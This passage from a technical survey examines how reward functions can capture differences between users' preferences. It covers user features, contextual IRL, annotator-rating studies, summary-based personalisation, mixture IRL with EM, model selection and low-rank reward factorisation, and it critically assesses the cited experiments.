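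A shared model of error works less well if users make different errors. Some people may mean to read the article every evening but give in to the picture each time. An analyst who assumes that errors are random will conclude that these people prefer pictures. Giving each user their own model of error helps only if the analyst holds something else fixed, as Liu and colleagues do with the reward function and Cai and Li do with μ. But these may also differ between users.

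A weaker assumption is enough to show that preferences differ. If errors can weaken a preference but never reverse it, two people who understand a question in the same way and reliably give opposite answers must want different things. Their answers don't show how strong either preference is, and the inference fails if people have default tendencies. Xing proves that with unrestricted defaults, any reward function fits any set of comparisons.

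Another approach is to observe people in several environments. We saw earlier that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, but that result assumes the person's noise scale and way of planning are known. Extra environments can't help compare the strength of two users' preferences, because doubling all of a user's rewards and their noise scale leaves their behaviour unchanged in every environment. Extra environments also don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

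Changing the environment is more useful for detecting constraints. If the city runs the bus every evening and the person who stayed at home starts going out on 88% of evenings, the lack of a bus was the obstacle. If they still stay at home, they may prefer it, or they may not have heard about the new service. The analyst has to observe the same person before and after the change, because comparing a person who has a bus with one who doesn't would mix the effect of the bus with any other difference between them.

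Some studies use differences between people as evidence. Rawat and Rust cite a result that observing experts who plan different distances ahead can identify both their rewards and their discount factors. But the experts in that setting share a reward function, so the method can't show whether their preferences differ. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) uses circumstances that each affect only one thing, such as an option's reward or people's attention costs. With suitable normalisations, the effects of these circumstances on choices can identify rewards, attention costs and mistaken beliefs, though the results are weaker for one of the options if the analyst doesn't know people's prior beliefs. This benchmark result assumes no unobserved differences between people.

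Analysts can also ask people directly, for instance by offering gambles with stated probabilities, which keeps beliefs out of the answers. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) finds that adding such gambles to other choices can in principle identify how much people value the outcomes and how closely their choices follow those values. Adding the gambles doesn't reliably identify people's beliefs about other events, and with realistic amounts of data, estimates of their values improved much less than expected.

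Asking people what they want also has problems. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. People also tend to overlook their own biases. If these effects vary from person to person, two users with the same preferences may describe them differently. An answer is itself a kind of behaviour, so interpreting it requires some assumption about how people arrive at their answers.

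Questions about options and beliefs are easier to check than questions about values. If someone who stays at home says that no bus runs near their house in the evening, a timetable will show whether they are right, which points to a missing option, or wrong, which points to a mistaken belief.

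## Does it help to add user features to the state?

The simplest way to relax the homogeneity assumption is to let the reward depend on something the analyst already knows about each user, such as their age. Li and de Rijke tried this with logs from an archaeological museum where visitors could enter their personal details before looking at the displays.

### Children and adults in a museum

The museum had displays on eight topics, with three objects per topic. Five months of logs contained about 21,000 sessions. Li and de Rijke dropped those with no interactions or no information about the visitor's age, which left 4,694 sessions: 1,135 by children and 3,559 by adults.

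Li and de Rijke described each situation by its topic, which of the three objects the visitor was looking at, and whether the visitor spent up to 30 seconds, 30 to 90 seconds or longer on it. This gives 8 × 3 × 3 = 72 situations and 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 binary features. An action was the choice of the next topic. They ran maximum-entropy IRL separately for children and adults. The table shows the topic weights they report, and the same weights after subtracting each group's average.

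| Topic | Adults, reported | Children, reported | Adults, relative to average | Children, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| Religion | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 | −1.23 | −0.62 |
| Entertainment | 0.91 | 1.24 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Trade | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
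| Army | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.16 | −0.42 |

Only the differences between topic weights matter, because every situation has exactly one topic and the model has no action for leaving, so adding a constant to all eight weights would change no predictions. The reported weights for architecture, −0.71 for adults and 0.27 for children, therefore don't show that adults dislike it and children like it. The last two columns show that architecture is the least rewarding topic for both groups. Li and de Rijke attribute the children's higher weight for death to curiosity about scary things, but death is also below average for both groups.

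The adults' weights are more spread out, possibly because adults followed their preferences more closely. Multiplying the adults' relative weights by 0.56 gives the children's to within 0.17 for every topic except the army, where it gives 0.09 and the actual value is −0.42. The army weights are therefore the best evidence in the table that the groups have different tastes and not just different noise scales.

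Even this difference may be due to chance, because Li and de Rijke report no error bars and no test on held-out sessions. They could check by repeatedly splitting the visitors at random into groups of 1,135 and 3,559 and seeing how often the fitted weights differ this much.

Another possible explanation is that the museum used visitors' details to personalise its content, so children and adults may have seen different material on the same topic. The weights for the three objects are also hard to interpret. Li and de Rijke think that the children's weights vary more because most children look only at the first objects. But in their model, visitors choose only the topic, and the transition probabilities determine which object they see and for how long, so skipping the later objects counts as chance rather than choice.

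### Why an added feature cancels

Fitting a separate reward function to each group requires the analyst to define the groups in advance, and Li and de Rijke note that this works only with a fairly small number of user features. Ten yes-or-no features would create 1,024 groups, with fewer than five of the museum's sessions in each on average. They also mention the other design, which makes user features part of the state and fits one reward function to all sessions.

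The obvious way to do this has no effect. Let x be 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, and add x to the reward function with a weight β:

r(s, x) = θ·φ(s) + βx

A session with T situations then has a total reward of θ·φ(τ) + Tβx, and its probability is

exp(θ·φ(τ)) · exp(Tβx) / Σ exp(θ·φ(τ′)) · exp(Tβx)

The sum runs over all sessions τ′ of the same length that this visitor could have had. The visitor's age is the same in all of them, so exp(Tβx) cancels, like the constants that dropped out of a single user's choices. The model makes the same predictions for children and adults whatever the value of β, so the data cannot determine β. If visitors can leave early, β can represent children staying longer than adults, but not children preferring different exhibits.

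User features affect choices only if they interact with features of the situation:

r(s, x) = (θ + Γx)·φ(s)

Γ has one row for each situation feature and one column for each user feature. In the museum, θ contains the 14 weights for adults and Γ contains the 14 differences between children's weights and adults' weights. The model therefore has 28 parameters instead of 14, and two separate fits would also have 28. Only 22 of them affect choices between sessions of equal length, because one topic, one object and one duration can serve as the zero point for each group.

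With more user features, interactions need far fewer parameters than separate fits. Ten yes-or-no features would require 14 × 11 = 154 parameters with interactions and 14 × 1,024 = 14,336 with separate fits. The reduction comes from assuming that effects add up, so that being a child changes the taste for architecture by the same amount whatever language the visitor speaks. Analysts can add exceptions where they have enough data. They can also penalise large values in Γ, which keeps the groups' weights close together unless the data strongly support a difference.

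Setting Γ to zero brings back the homogeneity assumption, so comparing predictions for held-out sessions with and without Γ tests whether the user features help. Better predictions wouldn't prove that the groups have different preferences, however. If children can't read the long texts, for example, Γ will represent this as a dislike of long texts.

A neural network that takes both the user's features and the situation as inputs can learn how they interact without the analyst specifying the interactions. But if the network scores the user and the situation separately and adds the two scores, the user's score cancels as before.

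### Inverse reinforcement learning with contexts

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, study reward functions of the form

r_c(s) = cᵀWφ(s)

The context c is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and stay fixed during a session. Each row of the matrix W is a complete set of reward weights, and the context determines how to blend the rows. If a child in the museum has the context (1, 0) and an adult has (0, 1), the first row of W contains the children's weights and the second contains the adults'.

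Their main algorithm, a version of mirror descent, assumes that people behave optimally in each context. It repeats these steps:

1. Take a context and a demonstration from it.
2. Compute the best policy for that context under the current W.
3. Compare the discounted feature totals of this policy with those of the demonstration.
4. Reduce the weights of features that the policy collects more of than the demonstrator did, and raise the weights of those it collects less of. The size of each change is proportional to the corresponding entry of c, so a child's session changes only the children's row.
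5. Rescale W to a fixed size.

The result is the average of all the matrices along the way. The algorithm minimises the average amount by which the best policy under W would outperform the demonstrator, measured by W itself. With d context entries, k situation features and a discount factor γ, Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that after T rounds this gap exceeds its minimum by at most a constant times

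√(log(dk)) / ((1 − γ)√T)

Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, but adding features barely affects it. This version requires the weights in W to be non-negative and add up to 1. Another version allows negative weights but replaces √(log(dk)) with √(dk). One demonstration per context is enough for both, because the errors average out over many contexts. However, a small gap only means that the demonstrations are nearly optimal under W, which can be true even if W is wrong.

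Belogolovsky and colleagues also tested standard IRL with the context treated as part of the state. On a grid with 12 positions, computing time rose with the number of contexts, because each context adds another copy of every position. Their own algorithm took the same time however many contexts there were, because it solves the problem for one context at a time.

In a driving simulation, the context set the priorities between speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. An ambulance might leave the road to save time, for example, while safety would come first for a bus. The algorithm learned to drive well in contexts that were not in the training data. It also performed well in new contexts in a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where the context described the patient. In both simulations, though, Belogolovsky and colleagues constructed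 the true reward function from the context, so the context fully determined the reward. A user's age or gender is much less informative about what they want.

### Which features predict people's judgements?

Most of the recent evidence comes from tasks in which people rate texts. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 American annotators gave about 147,000 ratings of qualities such as politeness, offensiveness and safety. It trained a language model to predict each annotator's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), ID number, or both.

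When the training data included other ratings by the same annotators, the four attributes improved the model's predictions a little. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to it made no substantial difference. For annotators who were not in the training data, neither the attributes nor the number improved predictions more than negligibly. The number could not have helped with new annotators, but the attributes should have if the model had learned how they relate to people's judgements.

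Orlikowski and colleagues found that the attributes mainly helped with annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the test data. They brought no consistent gain for common combinations. The model had apparently learned to recognise individuals by their attributes. An analyst who tests user features only on users already in the log can therefore easily overestimate how well they will work for new ones. Orlikowski and colleagues also cite conflicting evidence from a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which demographic attributes improved predictions and identification numbers made them worse.

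In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues found that a new user's past choices are more useful than demographic attributes. They trained a language model on half of the raters in each dataset and tested it on the other half. For each new rater, the model received either no information, the rater's demographic attributes, some of their earlier ratings, or a value profile, a short description of the person's values that another language model wrote from those ratings.

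Earlier ratings significantly improved predictions on all four large datasets. Value profiles preserved over 70% of this improvement. Demographic attributes, available for three of these datasets, usually added little, but they beat the profiles on a survey of Americans' political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. Combining profiles and demographic attributes generally worked best.

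*Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reports a similar pattern in predicting how Reddit users would judge others' behaviour. Demographic details were the most useful of the things users had revealed about themselves, but five of the user's own comments on similar cases helped more. Using many or all of their posts gave worse results, so the relevance of past behaviour matters as well as the amount.

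A feature can also predict ratings well but be useless for predicting choices. *PluriHarms* (2026) finds that people who have seen more toxic content online or use social media more tend to rate prompts to AI systems as more harmful. Men, liberals and people with more education tend to rate them as less harmful. Race, income, sexual orientation and the importance of religion did not significantly predict ratings on their own.

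These effects come from a model that gives each prompt its own baseline and adds a fixed amount for the rater's traits. If men rate every prompt half a point lower, they still agree with women about which of two prompts is worse, because the half point cancels from the comparison, as βx did. *PluriHarms* also finds that combinations of traits affect ratings, but a combination is still a property of the rater, so its effect also cancels unless it differs between prompts. Effects that cancel from comparisons still matter if a system has to decide whether something is harmful enough to block.

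### Describing users in words

*Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an early attempt to combine what users say about themselves with what their choices reveal. The method places two descriptions of the user before each prompt: text, such as demographic details and stated preferences, and a list of numbers that training adjusts to fit that user's choices. New users get a generic list.

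In one experiment, Li and colleagues simulated ten people who compared summaries, three of whom always preferred the shorter one. The trained model gave these three people empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as ideal behaviour because it follows from the simulated preferences. Hardly any real person who likes short summaries would want an empty one, so the result also illustrates the risk of applying a fitted preference to options outside the data.

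They also used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated their answers. Models with learned numbers beat a model that received only the text in 62% to 66% of comparisons. This suggests that people's choices contain information missing from their demographic details and stated preferences. But the test covered only 76 prompts from 20 people, and GPT-4o judged the answers. A tie also counted as a win for both sides, so two equally good models could both score above 50%. In a larger test with 256 prompts from 70 people, a model with learned numbers and no text won 65% of comparisons.

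*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS), which describes each user with a written summary instead of numbers. PLUS keeps the Bradley-Terry model, but the reward for an answer also depends on the summary.

One language model, the summariser, reads a few of the user's past choices and writes the summary. Another, the reward model, reads the summary and gives each new answer a reward. Training alternates between the two. The reward model learns to give higher rewards to the answers users chose. The summariser learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model, given the summary, assigns to the user's actual choice. A summary that raises the rewards of both answers equally therefore doesn't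 increase the summariser's reward.

Nam and colleagues first tested PLUS on artificial users. In one dataset, half of the users preferred to talk about cats and half about dogs. Before training, the summariser sometimes wrote that a user liked short, factual answers, without mentioning either animal. After training, it wrote that the user was interested in cats. In two harder datasets, users differed in which qualities of an answer they cared about, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted correctly.

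| Users | One reward function for all | Past choices, not summarised | Untrained summaries | PLUS | True or self-stated preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 44.2% | 100% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Two qualities | 58.1% | 59.6% | 59.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Four qualities | 53.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% | 62.1% | 70.6% |
| PRISM, known users | 59.8% | 60.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% | 62.6% |
| PRISM, new users | 62.9% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 62.3% |

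PLUS did clearly better than a single reward function for the artificial users. Training the summariser mattered more than its size. On the two-quality dataset, accuracy was only 59.3% with summaries by the much larger GPT-4o. PLUS worked nearly as well, at 68.3%, when it saw only the answers users had chosen, which is useful because ordinary chat logs seldom contain rejected answers. However, Nam and colleagues limited the two harder datasets to comparisons on which the different kinds of users disagreed, so personalisation helped more than it would in an ordinary mix of questions.

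The gain was much smaller for the real people in PRISM. For known users in new conversations, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices correctly and the single reward function 59.8%. The test had about 1,000 comparisons, so each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. For new users, PLUS did worse than the single reward function, although it had examples of their past choices. Distributional preference learning, which like the single reward function doesn't distinguish between users, did best with 65.3%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to too little data for such varied preferences, which let the unpersonalised models do well by predicting the majority's choice.

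They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o and had it write answers for 308 new users. A reward model scored the personalised answers higher than the ordinary ones 72% of the time. No users took part in this comparison. The reward model used people's self-stated preferences, and for new users such a model predicted actual choices no better than the single reward function.

A test against the users' own choices is more informative. GPT-4o predicted 65.9% of new users' choices without the summaries and 72.1% with them. The newer GPT-4.1 predicted 74.35% with or without the summaries, which is better than GPT-4o's result with them.

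### Users with the same features

People with identical features can still want different things. Suppose that, on average, children value the picture of a panda 1 unit more than the article, and adults value the article 1 unit more than the picture. Suppose also that the difference in value is normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A quarter of the children then prefer the article, and a quarter of the adults prefer the picture. With equal numbers of children and adults, showing everybody the same thing is wrong for half of the users, and choosing by age is wrong for a quarter.

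Adding age to the state helps here, although age explains only 31% of the variation in reward differences. But the system will show the picture every time to a child who likes to read, and if it never offers the article, the log will contain no evidence of the mistake. Sorensen and colleagues warn that grouping people by their characteristics can lead to this kind of stereotyping because it ignores disagreement within groups.

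A user's own choices can correct the group estimate. We saw earlier that a pooled estimate is more accurate than one based on a single user's n choices as long as n is below about 4/τ², where τ is the standard deviation of users' reward differences. If a feature explains a share R² of the variance τ², the estimate for the user's group is more accurate as long as

n < 4 / (τ²(1 − R²))

For τ = 0.5, the threshold is 16 choices without the feature. It rises to about 18 if the feature explains a tenth of the variance, and to 32 if it explains half. Weak features are therefore most useful for users with very short histories. An analyst can start from the group estimate and adjust it as the user makes more choices, rather than switch from one estimate to the other.

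User features also create privacy risks. In the data that Orlikowski and colleagues used, age, gender, race and education were enough to single out some annotators without their names. Even if users aren't asked for a feature, it can sometimes be inferred from their choices. If half the users are children, who all value the picture 1 unit more than the article, and half are adults, who all value it 1 unit less, then a user who clicks the picture in three independent searches has a 95% probability of being a child.

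Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive information before training any reward model that depends on the user. They see an advantage in written summaries over lists of numbers, because users can read what the system has inferred about them. They also suggest letting users edit or delete parts of their summaries, but they have not tested whether users would do so or whether the corrections would improve predictions.

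## Can users be sorted into types from behaviour alone?

When users with the same recorded features want different things, the analyst can look for types in their behaviour. Mixture IRL assumes that the population consists of a few hidden types, each with its own reward function, and estimates the reward functions and the membership of the types together. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) set out the basic method in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, partly with surveillance in mind. In a train station, for example, some people buy a ticket and go to their train while others wait to pick somebody up. A system that had learned these common aims could classify newcomers by what they do.

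### Sorting and refitting

The analyst chooses the number of types, K, and gives each type k a guessed share ρ_k of the population and random reward weights θ_k. The analyst then alternates between two steps until the results stop changing.

1. Sort the users. Given the current reward functions, the probability that user i belongs to type k is

 w_ik = ρ_k P(D_i | θ_k) / Σ_j ρ_j P(D_i | θ_j)

2. Refit the types. The new share of type k is the average of w_ik over all N users, and its new weights θ_k are those that maximise

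 Σ_i w_ik log P(D_i | θ_k)

D_i is the whole record of user i, and P(D_i | θ_k) is its probability under the softmax rule. The refit for type k is ordinary IRL with each user's record weighted by w_ik. With maximum-entropy IRL, the refit ends when the model's predicted feature averages for type k equal the weighted averages in the log. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximisation (EM).

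Suppose there are two equally common types of user, and the first type chooses the left button 90% of the time while the second chooses it 10% of the time. The first type is nine times as likely to choose left, so a user who chooses left once has a 90% probability of being the first type. After three left choices the odds are 9³ = 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.9%. A right choice cancels a left one, so two lefts and a right bring the probability back to 90%.

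Sorting takes much longer when the types behave more alike. If one type chooses left 60% of the time and the other 40%, each left choice multiplies the odds that the user is the first type by only 1.5. The analyst needs about 60 choices on average to be 99% sure of a user's type, compared with about four for the types at 90% and 10%.

The method also has to estimate these rates. Suppose many users make three choices each, and the analyst first guesses 60% and 40%. One round of sorting and refitting moves the estimates to 71% and 29%, the next to 84% and 16%, and after four rounds they are at 90% and 10%. If each user makes only one choice, the estimates stay at 60% and 40%, because those rates fit an even split as well as the true rates do.

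The method can also fail because of its starting weights. If every user starts with a 50% weight on each type, both refits return the same reward function as pooling all users, however many choices there are. Random starting weights avoid an exact tie, but EM can still stop at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Analysts usually run EM from several starts and keep the best result. For a better start, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) propose in *LiMIIRL* to group the trajectories by their features and begin EM from those groups.

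For a new user, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues compute the probability of each type from the user's behaviour so far, then average the types' reward functions, weighted by these probabilities. The system acts to maximise the averaged reward. Choices don't reveal how the types' rewards compare in size. Fixing the noise scale at 1 for everyone therefore gives more influence over the average to types whose members choose more consistently.

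To test the method, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues had one person drive a simulated car on a busy highway in four styles. One was to avoid collisions but not worry about leaving the road, and another was to hit every car while staying on it. The system learned the style of a further drive better when it used the types than when it pooled all the drives or used only the new one. However, the four styles were designed to be distinct, and the same person acted out all of them.

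### Types of chatbot user

The same alternation works for comparisons of chatbot answers. Chidambaram and colleagues combine EM with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. DPO treats the chatbot's own probabilities as a statement of reward:

r(y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the same probability before training, and β is a constant. The reward is positive for answers that training has made more likely.

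Each of the K types has its own chatbot. Suppose β is 1 and the first type's chatbot gives answer A twice as often as the original chatbot, and answer B half as often. A's reward is then higher than B's by ln 2 + ln 2 = 1.39, so a user of this type should pick A 80% of the time. If the second type's chatbot does the reverse, its users should pick A 20% of the time. If the two types are equally common, a user who picks A has an 80% probability of belonging to the first type. In the next round of training, this comparison gets a weight of 0.8 for the first chatbot and 0.2 for the second.

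The result is an estimate of how common the types are and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it, a response strategy for each. This requires training and storing K language models. The sorting step also needs several choices per user to work well. In the simulation described earlier, each user made only one, which may partly explain why the models for hidden types fell far short of those trained on labelled data.

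### Shared constraints and changing aims

Plain mixture IRL assumes that types can differ in everything they want and that each user's aims stay the same. Both assumptions can be too simple.

If nobody in a log walks through a lake because it is impassable, each type's inferred reward function may wrongly include a dislike of water. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) separate such shared constraints from personal weights. They add a set C of forbidden states to the maximum-entropy formula, so that trajectories through C have zero probability and drop out of the sum Z. Forbidding a state that nobody visited leaves fewer alternatives, which makes the recorded trajectories more probable. The method forbids an unvisited state only if this gain exceeds a threshold.

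In a test on a small grid, with 10 trajectories from a type that likes grass and 10 from a type that likes rocks, the method recovered each type's favourite terrain and correctly marked the water as forbidden. But it also marked as forbidden some ordinary squares that neither type had happened to visit. The method also requires constraints to apply to everyone. If only some users lack an evening bus, it would model their nights at home as a preference.

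Aims can change within a session. Someone who reads articles about pandas for homework and then looks at pictures for fun has two clear aims, but a model with fixed types may file this user under a third type that is indifferent. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) sort individual steps instead of whole records in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. The probability that aim k is behind step t is proportional to

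f_k(history) · π_k(a_t | s_t)

The first factor comes from a small neural network that keeps a running memory of the session, so it can learn, for instance, that an animal that has just drunk is likely to want something else. The second factor measures how well aim k explains the action.

Their main data came from ten thirsty mice that explored a dark labyrinth of 127 junctions and ends for seven hours. Water was available at one of the ends, at most once every 90 seconds. With three aims, the model found one reward function that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance and one that spreads out over the maze. It gave the mice's actual moves in held-out data a typical probability of 52%, compared with 42% for a model with a single aim. Sheng and colleagues also applied the model to recordings of people operating robot arms by remote control. It divided the recordings into approaching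 or leaving an object, grasping, carrying and idling. These aims are stages of a task and don't show that people differ, since all the operators may have wanted the same result.

### Grouping behaviour before learning rewards

The methods so far sort people by which reward function best explains their behaviour. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) instead presents CoMI-IRL, a method that first groups similar trajectories and then fits a reward function to each group.

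CoMI-IRL uses a neural network to turn each trajectory into a list of numbers. During training, the network processes every trajectory twice, with different random parts switched off each time, and learns to place the two results close together and far from those of other trajectories. CoMI-IRL then links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and looks for densely connected groups, so the analyst doesn't need to specify the number of groups.

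Mone and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots, each with demonstrations of three or six behaviours such as running forwards, running backwards and balancing. The table compares it with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns groups and rewards together and needs K and a few labelled examples. The scores are adjusted Rand indices, where 1 means the groups match the true behaviours exactly and values near 0 mean they match no better than chance.

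| Robot task | True number of behaviours | CoMI-IRL | Same grouping without the neural network | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct K | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

In three of the five tasks, simple grouping of the raw trajectories was already perfect or nearly perfect, so the behaviours were easy to tell apart. Human preferences may produce subtler differences, and Mone and colleagues say the method still needs a study with real-world data. The behaviours were also equally common, with 100 demonstrations each.

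The score for Reacher was lower because CoMI-IRL found twelve groups where there were only six targets. The robot arm could reach each target with its elbow bent either way, and CoMI-IRL put the two elbow positions in separate groups. Mone and colleagues count this as a success because it revealed a real difference in behaviour, but it is a problem for inferring preferences. The true reward depended only on the distance between fingertip and target, whereas the fitted reward functions also penalised the other elbow position. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the true reward and 1 is the worst, they scored 0.71 on average, compared with 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct K. Merging groups by taking the higher of their rewards in each situation improved CoMI-IRL's score to 0.54, but an analyst has to know beforehand which groups differ only in how they do the task.

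Grouping by behaviour also ignores what else people could have done. A driver who hates motorways but lives where the motorway is the only road will be grouped with motorway enthusiasts. Mixture IRL avoids this mistake if the analyst knows the available routes. A driver with only one route takes it with probability 1 whatever their reward function, so the trip is no evidence of their type.

### Students who choose how to study

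In *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, Islam (2026) studied undergraduates who used an online probability tutor. Before each problem, students chose whether to solve it alone, see a worked solution or solve it together with the tutor. Islam combined EM with a method that learns a policy for each type directly, without an explicit reward function.

Islam treated 53 of 128 students as good examples to learn from, because they had moved to a higher-scoring group between the first test and the last or stayed in the top group. With four types, the model predicted 79.5% of choices correctly, compared with 73.7% for the same method with one type. In a stricter test, Islam found five types among 24 students from one semester and used them to predict the choices of 29 students from a later one. Accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 66.9% for one type.

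These gains may come partly from how students were sorted. Islam assigned the later students to the existing types, presumably based on their own choices. If the same choices were also used to test the model, each student could be matched after the fact to whichever of the five policies fit best. Sorting students by their choices on the first few problems and predicting their choices on the rest would avoid this.

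The four types in the first analysis had 25, 13, 11 and 4 members, and two of the five types in the second began with only two students each. Islam found no significant differences in test scores, learning gains or training time between the four types, but had already excluded the less successful students. The types could still reflect skill, since a student who finds a problem hard has good reason to ask for a worked solution. The model reduces this risk by including 57 measures of the student's performance so far in its description of each situation, so a single policy can assign different actions to strong and weak students.

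In hospital records from one source, models with several types predicted treatment decisions better than models with one type on every measure. In records from two other sources, they did better on only some measures.

### How many types?

Adding a type never lowers the best possible fit, because the extra type can be a copy of an existing one. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues got such copies in an early experiment with two simulated walkers, one that avoided puddles and one that ignored them. They set the number of types to five, and the method returned two different policies and three copies. Copies do little harm, but with noisier data, extra types tend to fit chance differences instead.

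Under standard criteria, each added type must therefore improve the fit by some minimum. For the Akaike information criterion (AIC), the log-likelihood must rise by at least 1 for every added parameter. In the grid experiment by Shah and colleagues, moving from one type to two, the true number, raised the average log-likelihood per trajectory only from −203.732 to −203.699. For a log of 20 trajectories, the total gain is about 0.7. A second type adds five parameters (four terrain weights and the type's share), so the gain would have to be at least 5, and an analyst using the AIC would choose one type. Shah and colleagues found the gain statistically significant over 50 simulated datasets, but an analyst normally has only one dataset.

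Another approach is to choose the K that best predicts data left out of the fit. For the mice, however, prediction kept improving up to six aims, the most that Sheng and colleagues tried, and for the robot arms it improved even more steeply. They chose three aims for the mice partly because the labyrinth had two obvious goals, and four for the robot arms because further aims produced segments too short to interpret. The improvement may be partly artificial. The network's input at each step included the action taken at that step, so if the test scores used the network's output directly, adding aims gave it more chances to select one that fitted that action.

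Bayesian methods can treat the number of types as unknown. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) give each demonstration its own reward function and link them through a shared prior distribution. Choi and Kim (2012) use a Dirichlet process in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*. Before using data on a user's behaviour, the model assigns the user to an existing type with probability proportional to its number of members, or to a new type with probability proportional to a constant α. It then multiplies each probability by how likely the user's behaviour would be under that type.

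This removes the need to fix K, but the analyst still has to choose α or a prior for it. With α = 1, the expected number of types, before any data on behaviour are included, is seven or eight among 1,000 users and about ten among 10,000. Mone and colleagues add that such methods require a great deal of computation when states and actions are continuous.

### Small groups

Every rule that guards against too many types makes small types harder to find. The Bayesian information criterion, which is stricter than the AIC for all but tiny datasets, requires each added parameter to raise the log-likelihood by at least half the natural logarithm of the number of users. With 1,000 users, a new type with 14 reward weights and a population share adds 15 parameters, so it must raise the log-likelihood by 7.5 × ln 1,000, or about 52. If a separate reward function raises the log-likelihood of each minority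 member's record by 1, a minority of 50 people will stay merged with a larger group, however much the difference matters to them. Longer records for each person would help by increasing the gain per member.

Even when the method finds a small type, placing a user in it takes more evidence than placing one in a large type. Suppose that 95% of users choose left 90% of the time and the other 5% choose right 90% of the time. A user who picks right on the first choice has only a 32% probability of belonging to the minority, which rises to 81% if they pick right again. A system that assigns each user to the most probable type after one choice would therefore treat everyone as part of the majority.

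### Are the types real?

A model with a few types can fit behaviour well even if users don't come in types. Suppose that users' probabilities of choosing left are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If each user makes three choices, a quarter of them will choose left three times, a quarter twice, a quarter once and a quarter never. Two equally common types that choose left about 79% and 21% of the time would produce the same split, so observing more users, each making three choices, wouldn't help to distinguish the two populations. With three choices per user on a single question, two suitable types can reproduce the results of any population.

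The approximation causes little error when records are short. After three left choices in a row, the probability that a user chooses left again is 80% in the evenly spread population, and the two-type model predicts 78%. After ten in a row, the true probability is 92%, but the two-type model can't predict more than 79%. An analyst with longer records would notice the misfit and add types, and would need still more as the records grew.

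Types can also reflect real differences between users that are not differences in preference. For example, with a fixed noise scale, the method would sort users like the two picture-lovers from the first section into separate types, although they differ only in noise.

Analysts can at least split the users at random, fit each half separately, and check whether the same types recur. This would expose groups that arose from chance or an unlucky starting point for the fit, but not the two false camps in the evenly spread population, which would appear in both halves. Those two groups may still be all the designer needs if there is room for only two versions of a page. If the page can adapt to each person, though, dividing users in two discards information from long records about users in the middle and at the extremes.

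## Can each user's reward be learned from a few choices?

A user whose tastes lie between two types fits neither of them well. Reward factorisation deals with this by letting each user mix a few shared reward functions in their own proportions:

r_u(x) = w_u·φ(x)

Here φ(x) lists the values of k shared reward functions, called the basis, at x, and w_u holds user u's k weights. Everyone's choices help determine the basis, but only user u's own choices determine w_u. Hidden types are the special case in which each user has a weight of 1 on one function and 0 on the others.

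*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to chatbots. An existing reward model turns each prompt and answer into a list of 4,096 numbers. LoRe multiplies this list by a matrix with k rows, one for each shared function. It fits the matrix and all users' weights together under the Bradley-Terry model. For a new user, LoRe keeps the matrix fixed and fits only that user's k weights.

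If 1,000 users each had a separate weight for each of the 4,096 numbers, the model would need 4,096,000 weights. With a basis of eight functions, the matrix has 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries and the users have 8,000 weights between them, for a total of 40,768 parameters. Each new user adds eight weights to learn instead of 4,096.

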